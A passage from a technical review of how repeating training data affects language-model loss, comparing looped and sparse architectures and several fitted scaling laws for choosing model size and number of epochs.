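Layer sharing has also returned, under the names looped and recursive transformers. In *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents*, Chen, Vegesna and colleagues (2026) trained models with 120 million to 1.4 billion parameters for ten epochs on 100 million tokens, so every model had fewer than one unique token per parameter. The middle block of layers ran between 1 and 12 times for each token.

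At every loop count, making the model larger eventually raised the held-out loss. With more loops, the loss started rising at a larger size and its minimum was lower. Chen and colleagues then compared models with equal compute, where a model with fewer loops has more stored parameters. The best loop count rose from about one at the smallest compute budget to about seven at the largest, where the looped model's loss was 0.11 lower than the loss without loops.

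The best weight decay setting is a second measure of overfitting, because a model that memorizes more needs stronger regularization. This setting rose fourfold, from 0.4 to 1.6, as the stored model grew from 6 to 18 layers, but it hardly changed with the number of loops. A control with separate weights for each pass also suggests that overfitting depends more on stored parameters than on computation. It did the same computation as the looped model but stored more parameters, and it was slightly better at the two smallest compute budgets and worse at the three larger ones.

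The benefit of looping depends on how much the data repeats. With fresh text, or with 250 million tokens repeated four times, one or two passes remained best at every budget. Strong weight decay reduced the advantage of extra loops but didn't remove it. Looping therefore seems to help mainly where a larger model would overfit.

Gülbahar, Edman and Fraser (2026), in *Squeezing More from Limited Data with Recursive Transformers*, trained models on even less text, 10 million or 100 million words, for ten epochs. They applied a single shared layer 4 to 32 times and averaged scores on three language tests. On 10 million words, a model with 27.6 million parameters did best at 16 passes, averaging 45.8 against 45.1 for the best standard model. On 100 million words, a model with 404 million parameters and 24 passes scored 63.9, while the best standard model scored 63.5 with 1.22 billion parameters.

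These margins are small. Scores also fell slightly beyond 16 passes, which Gülbahar and colleagues attribute to the difficulty of training a layer that feeds into itself many times. They did not retune the training settings for each number of passes, so the best number is uncertain.

### Sparse training

Sparse training holds a fixed share of a model's individual weights at zero, much as a mixture of experts switches whole sub-networks on and off. Wu, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *When Data Is Scarce*, changed the pattern of zeros during training. At intervals, the program removes the active weights closest to zero and activates the same number of inactive weights, chosen at random. Sparsity, S, is the share of weights at zero, so a model with N active parameters has the layout of a dense model with N/(1 − S) parameters.

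The group trained 500 models on C4, with 520 million, 1.3 billion or 2.6 billion unique tokens, 1 to 16 epochs, and sparsity from 0 to 93.75%. The corresponding dense sizes ran up to 1.92 billion parameters. They fitted the losses with

L = E + A × g(S)/N′^α + B/D′^β, where g(S) = (1 − S)^ε + P × S^μ.

The formula is the one-pass law with three changes:

- **The sparsity factor g(S)** lowers the model-size term for sparse models. At 50% sparsity the fitted constants give g = 0.855, so the model performs like a dense one with about 1.6 times its active parameters. At 93.75% the multiple is only about 2.2, although the layout is 16 times larger.
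- **Effective data D′** counts repeated tokens at a discount: D′ = U × [1 + R\* × (1 − e^(−(R−1)/R\*))]. The constant R\* sets how slowly repeats lose their value. It is 4.4 for dense models and 6.9 at 50% sparsity, and it peaks near 66%.
- **Effective parameters N′** applies the same kind of discount to active parameters beyond the number that suits the dataset. The allowance for these extra parameters peaks near 34% sparsity and then drops sharply.

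An appendix to the paper swaps the dense model's constants for data (4.4) and parameters (11.1), but only a data constant of 4.4 is consistent with the value of 6.9 at 50% sparsity. With these data constants, 16 epochs are equivalent to about 5.3 epochs of fresh text for a dense model and about 7.1 for a half-sparse one.

The law gives the lowest loss at 45 to 50% sparsity, where the benefits and drawbacks of adding zeros balance. Raising sparsity to about 66% keeps repeated data useful for longer, but from about 34% onwards it reduces the value of extra parameters, and the benefit from g(S) flattens out. This optimum barely moved when Wu and colleagues applied the law to 13 billion and 130 billion unique tokens, but their largest real dataset had 2.6 billion, so those figures are extrapolations. Matching the best dense loss with the fewest FLOPs requires a higher sparsity of 60 to 70% and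 takes about one-eighth of the dense model's FLOPs. That saving counts only operations on active weights, and current hardware often doesn't achieve it.

The law explained 98% of the variation in the runs used to fit it and 91% in held-out runs, which included dense-equivalent sizes up to 7.68 billion parameters. As Chai and Xiong point out, though, laws that discount repeated tokens can never predict a higher loss for a repeated run than for a single epoch on the same data, so the formula can describe repeats that stop helping but not repeats that do harm.

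The sparse-training results do not support counting total parameters. A model with half its weights set to zero has twice as many total parameters as a dense model with the same number of active weights. If the total mattered, as it does for mixtures of experts, the sparse model should have been hurt more by repetition, but it was hurt less. Counting only active parameters doesn't fully work either, because the two models have the same active count, so the law needs sparsity as a separate variable.

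The conflict with the mixture-of-experts results may arise because the models retain different sets of trained weights. A mixture keeps every expert throughout training, so each one can accumulate memorized text. Sparse training discards the weights it removes and starts new ones from zero, so the finished model holds only its active weights. If so, the relevant parameter count is the number of trained weights the model retains, which is the total for a mixture, the active weights for a sparse model and the weights in the distinct layers for a looped one. Replacing weights may also interrupt memorization, which would explain sparse models' extra resistance to repetition. No experiment has tested this directly, and Wu and colleagues offer no theory for why sparsity slows saturation.

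### More computation per token or more epochs

The claim that FLOPs matter little applies to computation per token, not to total computation. With a fixed model and dataset, the usual way to increase total FLOPs is to train for more epochs, which repeats the data more times.

Gülbahar and colleagues trained standard models for extra epochs until they had used as many FLOPs as the recursive models. This made performance worse at both dataset sizes, whereas using the extra computation for repeated passes through a shared layer had improved it.

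The balance is different when data is less scarce. In *Latent Feedback Is a Compute and Data Amplifier*, Huang, Dwivedi and colleagues (2026) studied a design that feeds the model's final internal state for one token into its input for the next. Training usually takes a second pass over the text to obtain those states, which increases computation per token by 20 to 27% but leaves the parameter count almost unchanged. They gave the feedback model and an ordinary one the same total compute, so the ordinary model could train for more epochs. The models had 60 to 778 million parameters and at least 12.5 unique tokens per parameter, not counting embeddings.

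Whether feedback or extra epochs helped more depended on the amount of unique text. With a budget of one ordinary epoch, feedback helped more above about 75 unique tokens per parameter. This threshold fell to 33 with two epochs and 12 with four, because each further repeat helps less. At 778 million parameters and 12.5 unique tokens per parameter, the ordinary model did better on a one-epoch budget, with 2.205 against 2.221 (lower is better), and the two tied at 2.095 on a four-epoch budget.

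| Unique tokens per parameter | Epochs | More computation per token | Same computation on more epochs |
|---|---|---|---|
| about 0.5 (Gülbahar and colleagues, 10 million words) | 10 or more | helps, up to 16 passes | hurts |
| 12.5 (Huang and colleagues) | 1 to 4 | helps less, until a tie at four epochs | helps more |
| 100 or more (Huang and colleagues) | 1 to 4 | helps more | helps less |

In the top row, extra epochs cause overfitting, so almost any other use of the compute is better. In the other rows the models did not overfit, so the better choice is whichever option brings the larger gain. The T5 experiments, with 256 epochs on about half a unique token per parameter, belong with the top row. Extra computation on each token looks harmless in those experiments partly because repetition is already doing so much damage.

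When the developer can choose the model's size, enlarging the model can also be a better use of compute than doing more computation per token. Huang and colleagues calculated from their fitted law that an ordinary model enlarged to use as much compute as the feedback model would reach a loss 0.006 to 0.012 lower in every case they fitted. But with less than one unique token per parameter, Chen and colleagues found that looping matched the best loss of enlarged models with 2.2 times less compute, even when they tuned weight decay for each size.

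## Grids of training runs and the laws fitted to them

Comparing architectures shows which factors matter, but a developer with a fixed corpus also needs to predict how much higher the loss will be after four epochs than after the same amount of training on fresh text, and whether eight epochs will be better or worse. Several groups have trained a few hundred small models over a grid of parameter counts (N), unique tokens (U) and epochs (R) and fitted a formula to the held-out losses. The formula estimates losses for settings between those tested and, with less confidence, beyond them. The choice of formula matters as much as the data, because fitting can only reveal effects for which the formula has a term. Losses in this section are in natural-logarithm units per token unless otherwise stated.

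### Counting repeated tokens at a discount

Muennighoff and colleagues ran the first large grid of this kind, training next-token models on subsets of C4. In some runs they fixed the corpus at 100 million, 400 million or 1.5 billion tokens and varied the model size and the number of epochs. In others they fixed the parameter count N and the total training tokens D and reduced the number of unique tokens U, so that every run with repeated data had a baseline trained with the same compute. They drew each smaller dataset from the larger ones, which reduces differences caused by the choice of text.

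Their law keeps the one-pass formula but replaces D with a smaller number, the effective data D′. Suppose each pass over the text is worth a fraction δ less than the pass before it. The first pass is worth U tokens, the second (1 − δ)U, the third (1 − δ)²U, and so on. The total after R epochs is

D′ = U + (1 − δ)U × [1 − (1 − δ)^(R−1)] / δ.

If we write R\* for (1 − δ)/δ and replace the power with an exponential, which is accurate when δ is small, we get the formula that Wu and colleagues later adapted to sparse models:

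D′ = U × [1 + R\* × (1 − e^(−(R−1)/R\*))].

The fit gave R\* = 15.4, so each pass is worth about 6% less than the previous one. Four epochs over U unique tokens count as 3.7U fresh tokens, and the three repeats are worth 91% as much as fresh text. Sixteen epochs count as about 10.6U, and the average repeat is worth 64% as much. However long training continues, the effective data D′ never exceeds 16.4U.

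Muennighoff and colleagues applied the same discount to parameters. Under the one-pass constants they used, the best model for U fresh tokens has about one parameter for every 20 tokens. Parameters beyond that number count for less and less. Their constant is 5.3, compared with 15.4 for extra epochs, so they lose their value about three times as fast.

The 8.7-billion-parameter model ended four epochs 0.5% above its compute-matched baseline, and the fitted law gives a gap of about 0.7%. About three-quarters of the predicted gap comes from the law's discount on parameters, because the one-pass rule matches 44 billion tokens to a model of only about 2.3 billion parameters.

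Test scores showed the same pattern. Muennighoff and colleagues trained a 2.8-billion-parameter model on a fixed total of 55 billion tokens, varying the number of epochs and training five times at each number. They averaged its scores on 19 language tasks, rescaled so that random guessing scores zero. The average was 20.9 after one epoch, 20.6 after four, 19.2 after fourteen and 14.1 after 44. The standard errors were 0.2 to 0.5, so the first two scores are indistinguishable.

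The "four epochs" rule, the advice that a developer can repeat a corpus up to four times with almost no harm to the model, comes from these results. People often leave out that all the models behind the rule trained on about 20 total tokens per parameter, so four epochs meant about five unique tokens per parameter, and 44 epochs meant fewer than half a unique token per parameter. The experiment therefore can't show what four epochs would do to a model with one unique token per parameter.

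The rule also doesn't tell developers when to stop if they have no more text, because it comes from comparisons with baselines that used the same amount of computation. In the runs on 100 million tokens, a 146-million-parameter model reached its lowest loss at 59 epochs. The best combinations had 20 to 60 times as many parameters and epochs as the one-pass optimum, a 7-million-parameter model. They needed about 7,000 times as much computation, which makes sense only if text is much harder to get than computing power.

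### A formula that cannot describe harm

The effective-data law and Wu and colleagues' version of it can predict that repeated data stops helping, but not that it raises the loss. Similarly, the discount on parameters can't predict that a larger model does worse.

The law fitted by Muennighoff and colleagues badly underestimated the loss of the 44-epoch runs, where loss rose midway through training. Models with 14, 44 and 83 million parameters, trained on 100 million tokens, all got worse at around 200 epochs and then improved again after many more, a pattern known as double descent. The group removed most runs of this kind before fitting, which left 182 runs.

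They gave two reasons for the choice. First, they suspected that better regularization would prevent the harm. They tried setting the learning rate and related quantities according to model size, but this made the loss of oversized models even higher. They had not tested dropout. Second, they argued that developers can stop training or choose a smaller model, so they don't need to know how bad the loss gets. But the learning-rate schedule depends on the planned length of a run, so developers have to choose the number of epochs in advance, and for that they need to know when the loss will start to rise.

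They also tried a formula in which the exponents α and β shrink as repeats accumulate, so that it can predict harm. Fitted to 296 runs, including the harmful ones, it described the damage from excess parameters, but it predicted that extra epochs would start to hurt only beyond the range of the grid, and it overestimated the value of the first repeats.

### Adding a penalty

Lovelace and colleagues, in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, count every repeated token in full and add a separate charge for overfitting. In its simplest form, the law is

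L = E + A/N^α + B/(R × U)^β + P × (R − 1) × N/U.

The first three terms are the law for one pass over D fresh tokens, so the last term is the predicted gap to the compute-matched baseline. This gap is zero at one epoch, grows with each repeat, and is larger when the model has more parameters per unique token.

The grid had nine model sizes from 15 million to 1 billion parameters, eight datasets of 50 million to 6 billion tokens from FineWeb, a large collection of filtered web pages, and up to 16 epochs. The compute budget did not cover every combination, and the runs that repeated data used only models of 25 to 500 million parameters and datasets of 50 to 800 million unique tokens. Lovelace and colleagues fitted the one-pass law to the single-epoch runs, held its constants fixed, and estimated the penalty for repetition from the law's remaining error on the runs that repeated data.

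The fitted value of P is 0.023. For the model with 1 billion parameters that makes four passes over 5 billion tokens, the penalty is 0.023 × 3 × 0.2 = 0.014. The three extra passes lower the data term by 0.159, so repeating is clearly worthwhile. With 1 billion unique tokens, the penalty would be five times as large.

This one-constant law explained 95% of the variation among the repeated runs, against 58% for the effective-data law refitted to the same runs. When Lovelace and colleagues fitted both laws to the 2023 runs on C4, which went up to 64 epochs, the one-constant law explained 94% and the effective-data law 87%. The coefficient P was only 0.0029 on C4, about an eighth of its FineWeb value, although both corpora are filtered web text. P hardly changed on an educational subset of FineWeb, but it fell by about 70% when weight decay was ten times stronger. It therefore seems to depend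 on the training set-up, so a number of epochs that is safe in one laboratory may not be safe in another.

A richer version of the penalty has four constants:

P × (R − 1)^δ × (N/U^γ)^κ, with δ = 1.68, κ = 1.35 and γ = 0.64.

The fitted law explained 99% of the variation in the repeated runs. Because δ is above 1, each repeat does more damage than the one before. For a model with 1 billion parameters and 1 billion unique training tokens, the law predicts the lowest loss at about five epochs. Its predictions for one, four, eight and sixteen epochs rank in the same order as the losses that Chai and Xiong measured for a model and dataset of that size, although Lovelace's repeated runs included no model larger than 500 million parameters.

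### A larger penalty and a lower loss

A larger model has a larger penalty but a smaller A/N^α term, and this decrease can be much bigger than the extra penalty. The table below applies the four-constant law to two model sizes from the grid, both trained on 400 million unique tokens.

| Epochs | Parameters | Model-size term | Data term | Penalty | Predicted loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 125 million | 0.808 | 0.578 | 0.007 | 3.231 |
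| 4 | 500 million | 0.533 | 0.578 | 0.046 | 2.995 |
| 8 | 125 million | 0.808 | 0.430 | 0.029 | 3.105 |
| 8 | 500 million | 0.533 | 0.430 | 0.190 | 2.991 |
| 16 | 125 million | 0.808 | 0.320 | 0.105 | 3.071 |
| 16 | 500 million | 0.533 | 0.320 | 0.680 | 3.371 |

The larger model's penalty is more than six times the smaller model's at every number of epochs. The larger model still has the lower loss at four and eight epochs, but at sixteen the penalty outweighs the advantage of size. Studies that measure the penalty and find that larger models are hurt more by repetition, and studies that measure the final loss and find that larger models do better on repeated data, can therefore both be right.

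In the table, the small model is still improving at sixteen epochs, while the large one gains almost nothing after four, so the two should train for different lengths of time.

### More parameters or more epochs

A developer with a fixed corpus and a growing compute budget can train a larger model or make more passes over the data. The 2023 and 2026 grids led to opposite advice about which to do.

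Muennighoff and colleagues recommended putting most of the extra compute into epochs. The two constants in their law imply that excess parameters lose value faster than repeated data, so extra compute soon lowers loss more when used for epochs than for parameters. By their law, the largest Galactica model should have had 40 billion parameters instead of 120 billion and trained for about 13 epochs instead of 4.25. They tested the advice with one pair of models, trained with equal compute on 25 billion unique tokens. A 6.3-billion-parameter model trained for 9.7 epochs reached a loss of 2.359, and an 8.7-billion-parameter model trained for 7.1 epochs reached 2.376.

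Lovelace and colleagues recommended larger models and fewer epochs. With unique data and compute fixed, doubling the model's parameters halves the number of epochs. In their law, the penalty grows faster with repeats (exponent 1.68) than with parameters (1.35). Going from eight epochs to four with a model twice as large cuts the predicted penalty by about 39%.

Lovelace and colleagues traced the disagreement to the one-pass constants in the 2023 law. Muennighoff and colleagues had fitted these constants to 54 data points from Hoffmann and colleagues' experiments on C4, not to their own runs. Those experiments used a different tokenizer, text processing and training code. Lovelace and colleagues found that the borrowed constants explained only 71% of the variation in the 29 single-epoch runs of the 2023 grid, while constants fitted to those runs explained 99%.

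The error affected the advice because the law had only two adjustable constants left to absorb it. With the borrowed baseline, the fitted constant for excess parameters was 5.3, a steep discount. With the corrected baseline, it rose to about 3,300, which amounts to no discount, and the law then favored larger models and fewer epochs. This reanalysis used the 2023 formula and data, so it doesn't depend on the new penalty being right.

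The trained pair, in which the smaller model won by 0.017, still needs explaining. *Practical Scaling Laws* (Bryant and Liu, 2026) compared repeated runs of the same configuration in the 2023 collection and found a median spread of 0.027, so one pair with this margin is weak evidence. The larger model may also have been too big for the compute budget. The best model for that budget has about 5.5 billion parameters even if all the text is fresh, according to the one-pass constants that Lovelace and colleagues fitted to the C4 runs. Some of the smaller model's advantage would then not come from repetition.

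Lovelace and colleagues also trained the models that each law recommended for three combinations of data and compute. The table gives the recommended size, the number of epochs, and the perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the held-out loss, so lower is better.

| Unique tokens and compute | One-pass law | Effective-data law | Four-constant penalty law |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250 million, 5 × 10¹⁸ FLOPs | 280 million, 12 epochs: 25.31 | 500 million, 7 epochs: 23.91 | 700 million, 5 epochs: 22.90 |
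| 500 million, 1 × 10¹⁹ FLOPs | 390 million, 8 epochs: 18.95 | 550 million, 6 epochs: 18.65 | 700 million, 5 epochs: 18.48 |
| 500 million, 2 × 10¹⁹ FLOPs | 700 million, 10 epochs: 20.44 | 950 million, 7 epochs: 19.34 | 2.2 billion, 3 epochs: 17.73 |

The larger model trained for fewer epochs did better in every comparison. In the last two rows, a developer who followed the one-pass law would have used twice the compute and gotten a worse model (20.44 against 18.95).

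The benchmark results are much less reliable than the comparison of losses. The penalty law's choices also had the best average over 19 tasks in all three rows. But when the group retrained the 700-million-parameter model from the second row, its average rose from 1.30 to 1.36 bits per byte, which matched the effective-data law's choice. Perplexity barely changed between the two runs (18.48 and 18.52).

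Putting more compute into model size also stops helping at some point. For 250 million unique tokens and 10¹⁹ FLOPs, the best setup under the penalty law was about 3 billion parameters and two epochs at the standard weight decay. That model reached a perplexity of 23.13, slightly worse than the 22.91 that a 700-million-parameter model had reached with half the compute.

The two groups' tests differed in unique tokens per parameter, with three to four for the 2023 pair and between 0.2 and 1.3 for the models in the table. When unique tokens are scarce relative to parameters, the penalty for repetition is large, and there is good evidence for training larger models for fewer epochs. With several unique tokens per parameter, the penalty is small, and the best split between model size and epochs depends mainly on the constants fitted to one-pass training, which each group has to estimate for its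 own set-up.

Bryant and Liu's own law leads to a third answer. It adds up three sources of difficulty,

h = a/N^α + b/D^β + c × N^γ/U^δ,

and converts h into a loss that always lies between the unavoidable minimum and the loss of a model that guesses every token at random. The last term is an overfitting charge, as in Lovelace's law, but it doesn't depend on the number of epochs. This is because Bryant and Liu define the loss as the lowest value reached at any point in training, so extra epochs can never make it worse. In the 2023 collection, the law predicted held-out runs better than the effective-data law did, with typical errors of 6.0% against 8.3% on the runs that used the most compute and 4.6% against 6.9% on those with the most unique tokens.

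Under this law, the best model size for a fixed corpus stops growing beyond a certain compute budget, and all further compute goes into epochs. Bryant and Liu also consider a developer who can buy more data. In an illustrative calculation with assumed overfitting constants, raising the price of data a thousandfold made the best model about 20 times smaller and raised the number of epochs from about 3 to 1,250. Lovelace and colleagues measured loss at the end of training, after overfitting had time to raise it, and their law favors fewer epochs. Much of the disagreement thus comes from whether the developer keeps the best checkpoint or the last one.

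### A ceiling that moves with the corpus

The 2023 law uses a single value of R\* for every model and dataset. Qin, Hamidieh and Alvarez-Melis (2026), in *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining*, tested whether one value is enough. They trained models of 14 to 600 million parameters on 30 million to 30 billion unique tokens for up to 64 epochs, and tuned the learning rate and weight decay instead of using one setting throughout.

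Their law gives each repeated token an effectiveness η between 0 and 1. A token with η = 0.5 is worth half a fresh one, and the data term becomes B/(U + η × U × (R − 1))^β. To measure η, they fitted the one-pass law and then found, for each repeated run, the value of η that reproduced its loss. It fell as the number of epochs increased, and the total contribution of the repeats leveled off. This is the same curve as in the 2023 law, with a ceiling R\* on how many extra copies of the corpus the repeats can be worth, except that the ceiling now varies:

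R\* = K × (U/N)^−0.42 × N^−0.41.

Letting the ceiling vary reduced the error in predicting the logarithm of the loss, for runs left out of the fit, from 0.028 to 0.020. The ceiling falls as model size or the number of unique tokens per parameter increases. At 20 unique tokens per parameter, it is about 19 for a model with 14 million parameters and about 4 for one with 600 million.

With the dataset held fixed, the fitted ceiling is nearly the same for all model sizes, because multiplying out the formula gives U^−0.42 × N^0.01, where N almost cancels. The ceiling falls as the corpus grows, from about 29 at 100 million unique tokens to 11 at 1 billion and 4 at 10 billion. Larger models appear to get less out of repeated text at a fixed number of tokens per parameter because they also have a larger corpus. The formula's two fitted exponents have 95% intervals of −0.71 to −0.15 and −0.55 to −0.35,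 so model size could still have a moderate effect in either direction.

The ceiling falls as the corpus grows, which seems to contradict the finding that larger datasets can be repeated more times before the model gets worse. Part of the explanation may be that the ceiling only marks where repeats stop helping. Like the 2023 law, this one cannot represent rising loss, because η can't be negative. Qin and colleagues also tuned the weight decay, and small datasets repeated many times needed much stronger settings. The stronger weight decay probably protected these runs from the overfitting that caused most of the harm in the T5 experiments. In Lovelace and colleagues' grid, the effective-data law also fitted much better when weight decay was strong, explaining 95% of the variation among repeated runs instead of 58%.

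Qin and colleagues conclude that four epochs is right only for models of around 3 billion parameters with about 20 unique tokens per parameter, and that larger models or corpora should use fewer. This is a fivefold extrapolation from their largest model, which had 600 million parameters. When they fitted the law to their two smallest sizes and used it to predict the other five, the typical error was about 8% of the loss, many times the 0.5% gap on which the four-epoch rule is based. For Muennighoff's 8.7-billion-parameter run, their constants give a gap of about 2% at four epochs, four times what Muennighoff's group measured. The corpora and training set-ups differ, but the comparison suggests that the law overestimates the harm from repetition in large models.

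### Unique tokens and parameters in the fitted penalties

Three of the fits include an explicit overfitting term, so we can compare how that term changes when one quantity doubles and the others stay the same.

| Fit | Twice the parameters N | Twice the unique tokens U | Both doubled | Twice the repeats R − 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lovelace and colleagues, FineWeb runs | × 2.5 | × 0.55 | × 1.4 | × 3.2 |
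| Lovelace and colleagues, 2023 C4 runs | × 1.7 | × 0.75 | × 1.3 | × 2.1 |
| Bryant and Liu, 2023 C4 runs | × 1.7 | × 0.55 | × 0.96 | no change, by construction |

In all three, more parameters increase the damage and more unique tokens reduce it. The effective-data law is consistent with this, since it discounts parameters only when a model is large for its corpus. These results support two of the strong factors in the 2023 ranking, using next-token models and far milder repetition than the T5 experiments. In Qin and colleagues' fit, more unique text also lowers the loss, but with tuned weight decay, model size has almost no separate effect on the value of repeats.

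The fits differ on what happens when a model and its corpus grow in proportion, and so on whether unique tokens per parameter is enough to predict the damage. In Lovelace and colleagues' fits, doubling both raises the penalty by 30 to 40%. In Bryant and Liu's fit, the penalty stays about the same, even though the fit uses the same 2023 runs as the second row. The uncertainty in their exponents is large, with 95% intervals of 0.61 to 1.70 for parameters and 0.69 to 1.61 for unique tokens. The difference matters to a developer applying a threshold from a 500-million-parameter experiment to a model a hundred times larger, because a 40% increase per doubling would multiply the penalty about ninefold.

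## Why studies disagree about model size

Like the fitted laws, experimental results on model size conflict. Xue and colleagues found that repetition hurts larger models more, whereas Muennighoff and colleagues trained an 8.7-billion-parameter model for four epochs with almost no harm. Chai and Xiong attribute most of this disagreement to differences in what each study holds fixed as the model grows.

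### One variable for the cost of repetition

To find a single rule behind the conflicting results, Chai and Xiong trained models of five sizes, from 23 million to 361 million parameters excluding embeddings, on Common Crawl pages. They trained each size with seven budgets, from 5 to 300 total tokens per parameter, and ran every budget with 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 epochs, for a total of 175 runs, 140 of them with repeated data. Every repeated run has a compute-matched baseline with the same number of training steps and the same learning-rate schedule, so only the data differ. They measured the baseline losses, whereas Lovelace and colleagues calculated theirs from a fitted law.

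The gap between a repeated run and its baseline, ΔL, followed

ΔL ≈ 0.0203 × z^1.07 bits per byte, where z = (R − 1) × N_total / U.

N_total is the parameter count, including embeddings, and z is the number of extra epochs divided by the number of unique tokens per parameter. The exponent is close to 1, so doubling z roughly doubles the damage.

Suppose a model with 400 million total parameters makes four passes over 1 billion unique tokens. It has 2.5 unique tokens per parameter and three extra epochs, so z = 3/2.5 = 1.2, and the formula gives an excess loss of about 0.025 bits per byte. If the same model makes four passes over 4 billion unique tokens, z falls to 0.3 and the excess loss to about 0.006.

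The formula also explains why harm seems to appear suddenly as epochs increase. When the total number of training tokens D is fixed, more epochs mean fewer unique tokens, so z grows in proportion to R × (R − 1), which is 2 at two epochs, 12 at four, 56 at eight and 240 at sixteen.

The fit explains 96% of the variation among the 113 repeated runs whose excess loss was above 0.002 bits per byte. Chai and Xiong ignored smaller gaps because changing only the random seed can produce a difference that large.

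Chai and Xiong's coefficient of 0.0203 is specific to their training recipe. At four bytes per token, it is about 0.056 natural-logarithm units per token, more than twice the 0.023 that Lovelace and colleagues found for the same ratio on FineWeb. Weight decay lowers this coefficient, and Chai and Xiong used none, so the difference is in the expected direction. The optimizer, the method that turns prediction errors into weight adjustments, also matters. Training a model of about 59 million parameters on 3.2 billion total tokens in eight epochs instead of one raised the loss by 0.048 bits per byte with the Muon optimizer and by 0.036 with AdamW.

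The formula has no separate term for model size. When Chai and Xiong added one, it changed the predicted damage by only about 4% across the grid. If that holds generally, a model and its corpus can grow together without changing how much repetition hurts, which agrees with Bryant and Liu. But in another of Chai and Xiong's sweeps, with models of 31 to 472 million parameters on a mixture of seven sources, the damage also shrank with size, as N_total^−0.46. For a model a hundred times larger, with a hundred times more text, that fit predicts about eight times less damage, while Lovelace's predicts about nine times more. Unique tokens per parameter therefore predict the damage well within a tenfold range of model sizes, but can't yet be used to forecast it for much larger models.

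### Three ways to enlarge a model

Chai and Xiong then ran three sets of experiments outside the grid, each with a different quantity held fixed as the model grows.

**Fixed unique tokens.** They trained eight sizes, from 14 million to 2 billion parameters, on the same 1 billion tokens, with a separate run and learning-rate schedule for each number of epochs. The three smallest models had no clear upturn in loss even at 64 epochs. The other five did:

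| Parameters | Best number of epochs | Change in loss, 2 epochs | Change in loss, 8 epochs | Change in loss, 32 epochs | Lowest measured loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 127 million | 15.3 | −0.046 | −0.088 | −0.087 | 1.015 |
| 252 million | 7.9 | −0.048 | −0.085 | −0.056 | 0.999 |
| 511 million | 5.8 | −0.067 | −0.102 | −0.009 | 0.993 |
| 1 billion | 4.1 | −0.063 | −0.068 | +0.191 | 0.979 |
| 2 billion | 3.6 | −0.065 | −0.045 | +0.496 | 0.964 |

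The changes are in bits per byte, relative to the same model after one epoch. The best number of epochs, estimated from a curve through the lowest measured points, roughly halves each time the model becomes four times larger. Larger models get much worse once they pass their best point. But each larger model beat every smaller one when training stopped at the right time, and a second epoch helped the large models more than the small ones.

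Seven models, ranging from 23 million to 1.2 billion parameters, were each trained on 2.5 unique tokens per parameter. On web text, the best number of epochs stayed between 3.7 and 4.4 at all sizes. On code from GitHub, it fell slightly as models grew, from 3.1 to 2.5. Training for too many epochs did much more harm on code. Twelve epochs beat one on web text at every size, by 0.014 to 0.043 bits per byte, but were worse than one on code by 0.16 to 0.25.

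Models of five sizes, from 45 million to 1.2 billion parameters, were each trained on a fixed total of 20 tokens per parameter. In the repeated runs, half of those tokens came from a subset that the model processed two or eight times. With eight repeats, the excess loss over fresh data on web text was 0.032 bits per byte for the smallest model and 0.022 for the largest, a third less. On code, the excess was a fifth lower for the largest model than for the smallest. With two repeats, it was at most 0.004 bits per byte at any size.

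Larger models did a little better in this last design, largely because of how z counts embeddings. Fixing the repeat pattern also fixes the unique tokens per parameter, so only the embedding table's share of the parameters changes. The total parameter count is 1.71 times the non-embedding count in the 45-million-parameter model and 1.08 times in the largest, which lowers z. From this, Chai and Xiong predicted a saving of 22 to 39%, close to what they measured.

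These designs explain why the two 2023 studies disagree. Xue and colleagues trained every T5 model on the same subset of 2²⁷ or 2²⁹ tokens, so the 2.8-billion-parameter model had about one-eleventh as many unique tokens per parameter as the smallest model, and a z about eleven times larger. In the Muennighoff group's four-epoch runs, the corpus grew with the model, at about five unique tokens per parameter, so z is about 3/5 = 0.6 at any size. At that value, the formula gives an excess loss of about 0.01 bits per byte, or roughly 1% of the loss.

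The formula matches the T5 experiments only in the direction of the effect. With 256 epochs on 2²⁷ tokens, z is about 470 for the smallest T5 model and 5,300 for the largest, but the grid stopped at about 100. At 5,300 the formula would give an excess loss of nearly 200 bits per byte, while guessing every byte at random gives a loss of 8. The T5 models also had a different training objective. Still, a developer who wants to use a small model's epoch count for a larger model should increase the unique text in proportion to model size.

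### The point where a repeat is worth half a fresh token

Chai and Xiong also measured the value of repeated tokens, by finding how many fresh tokens in a single epoch, U_eq, would give the same loss as the repeated run. The value of a repeated token is then

η = (U_eq − U) / (D − U).

For the 1-billion-parameter model that made four passes over 1 billion tokens, U_eq is about 2.8 billion, which gives the 59% quoted earlier.

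A second epoch was worth 0.87 to 1.02 of fresh text at every budget on the grid. After that the value depended strongly on the budget. At eight epochs it was zero or negative with 5 total tokens per parameter, but still about 0.65 with 300. Chai and Xiong summarized this with a critical epoch count, R_c, the number of epochs at which η falls to one half:

R_c ≈ 2.7 × (D/N)^0.24.

Here the parameter count N excludes embeddings. The measured values were 4.0 to 5.3 epochs for budgets up to 20 total tokens per parameter, about 7 to 8 at 100, and 10 to 12 at 300. Model size made almost no difference to these values.

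R_c rises with the budget because the harm from repetition falls faster than the benefit of fresh text. The harm falls almost in inverse proportion to the number of unique tokens per parameter, while the one-pass loss falls much more slowly as data accumulate, with an exponent of about 0.19. A model with plenty of text for its size therefore loses little by repeating data and has less to gain from fresh text.

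Training past R_c can still help when no more text is available. The 127-million-parameter model in the table above kept improving until about 15 epochs, when it had processed 120 tokens per parameter. At that training budget, R_c is about 8.5, so the repeats beyond it still helped, though much less than fresh tokens would have.

Chai and Xiong did find a link between R_c and the best use of compute. They combined their formula with a one-pass law to calculate how to divide a growing compute budget between parameters and epochs for a fixed corpus. Parameters and epochs should both grow roughly as the square root of compute, which keeps the total, counting repeats, at 16 to 24 tokens per parameter, until the loss stops improving. The loss stopped improving at 164 million parameters and 5.3 epochs for 500 million unique tokens, and at 297 million parameters and 5.6 epochs for 1 billion. In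 both cases, R_c was almost equal to that number of epochs.

Chai and Xiong concluded that a fixed corpus limits the useful size of a model, but their own fixed-corpus experiments weaken that conclusion. On 1 billion unique tokens, the 2-billion-parameter model reached the lowest loss, at four epochs. That is only 2 total tokens per parameter, while the grid they used to calculate the limit never went below 5. The limit applies only within that grid, and they acknowledge that larger models outside it would bring further gains. For a developer with a very large compute budget, the measurements agree better with Lovelace and colleagues' advice to train a larger model for fewer epochs.

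### Do repeats gain or lose value with more tokens per parameter?

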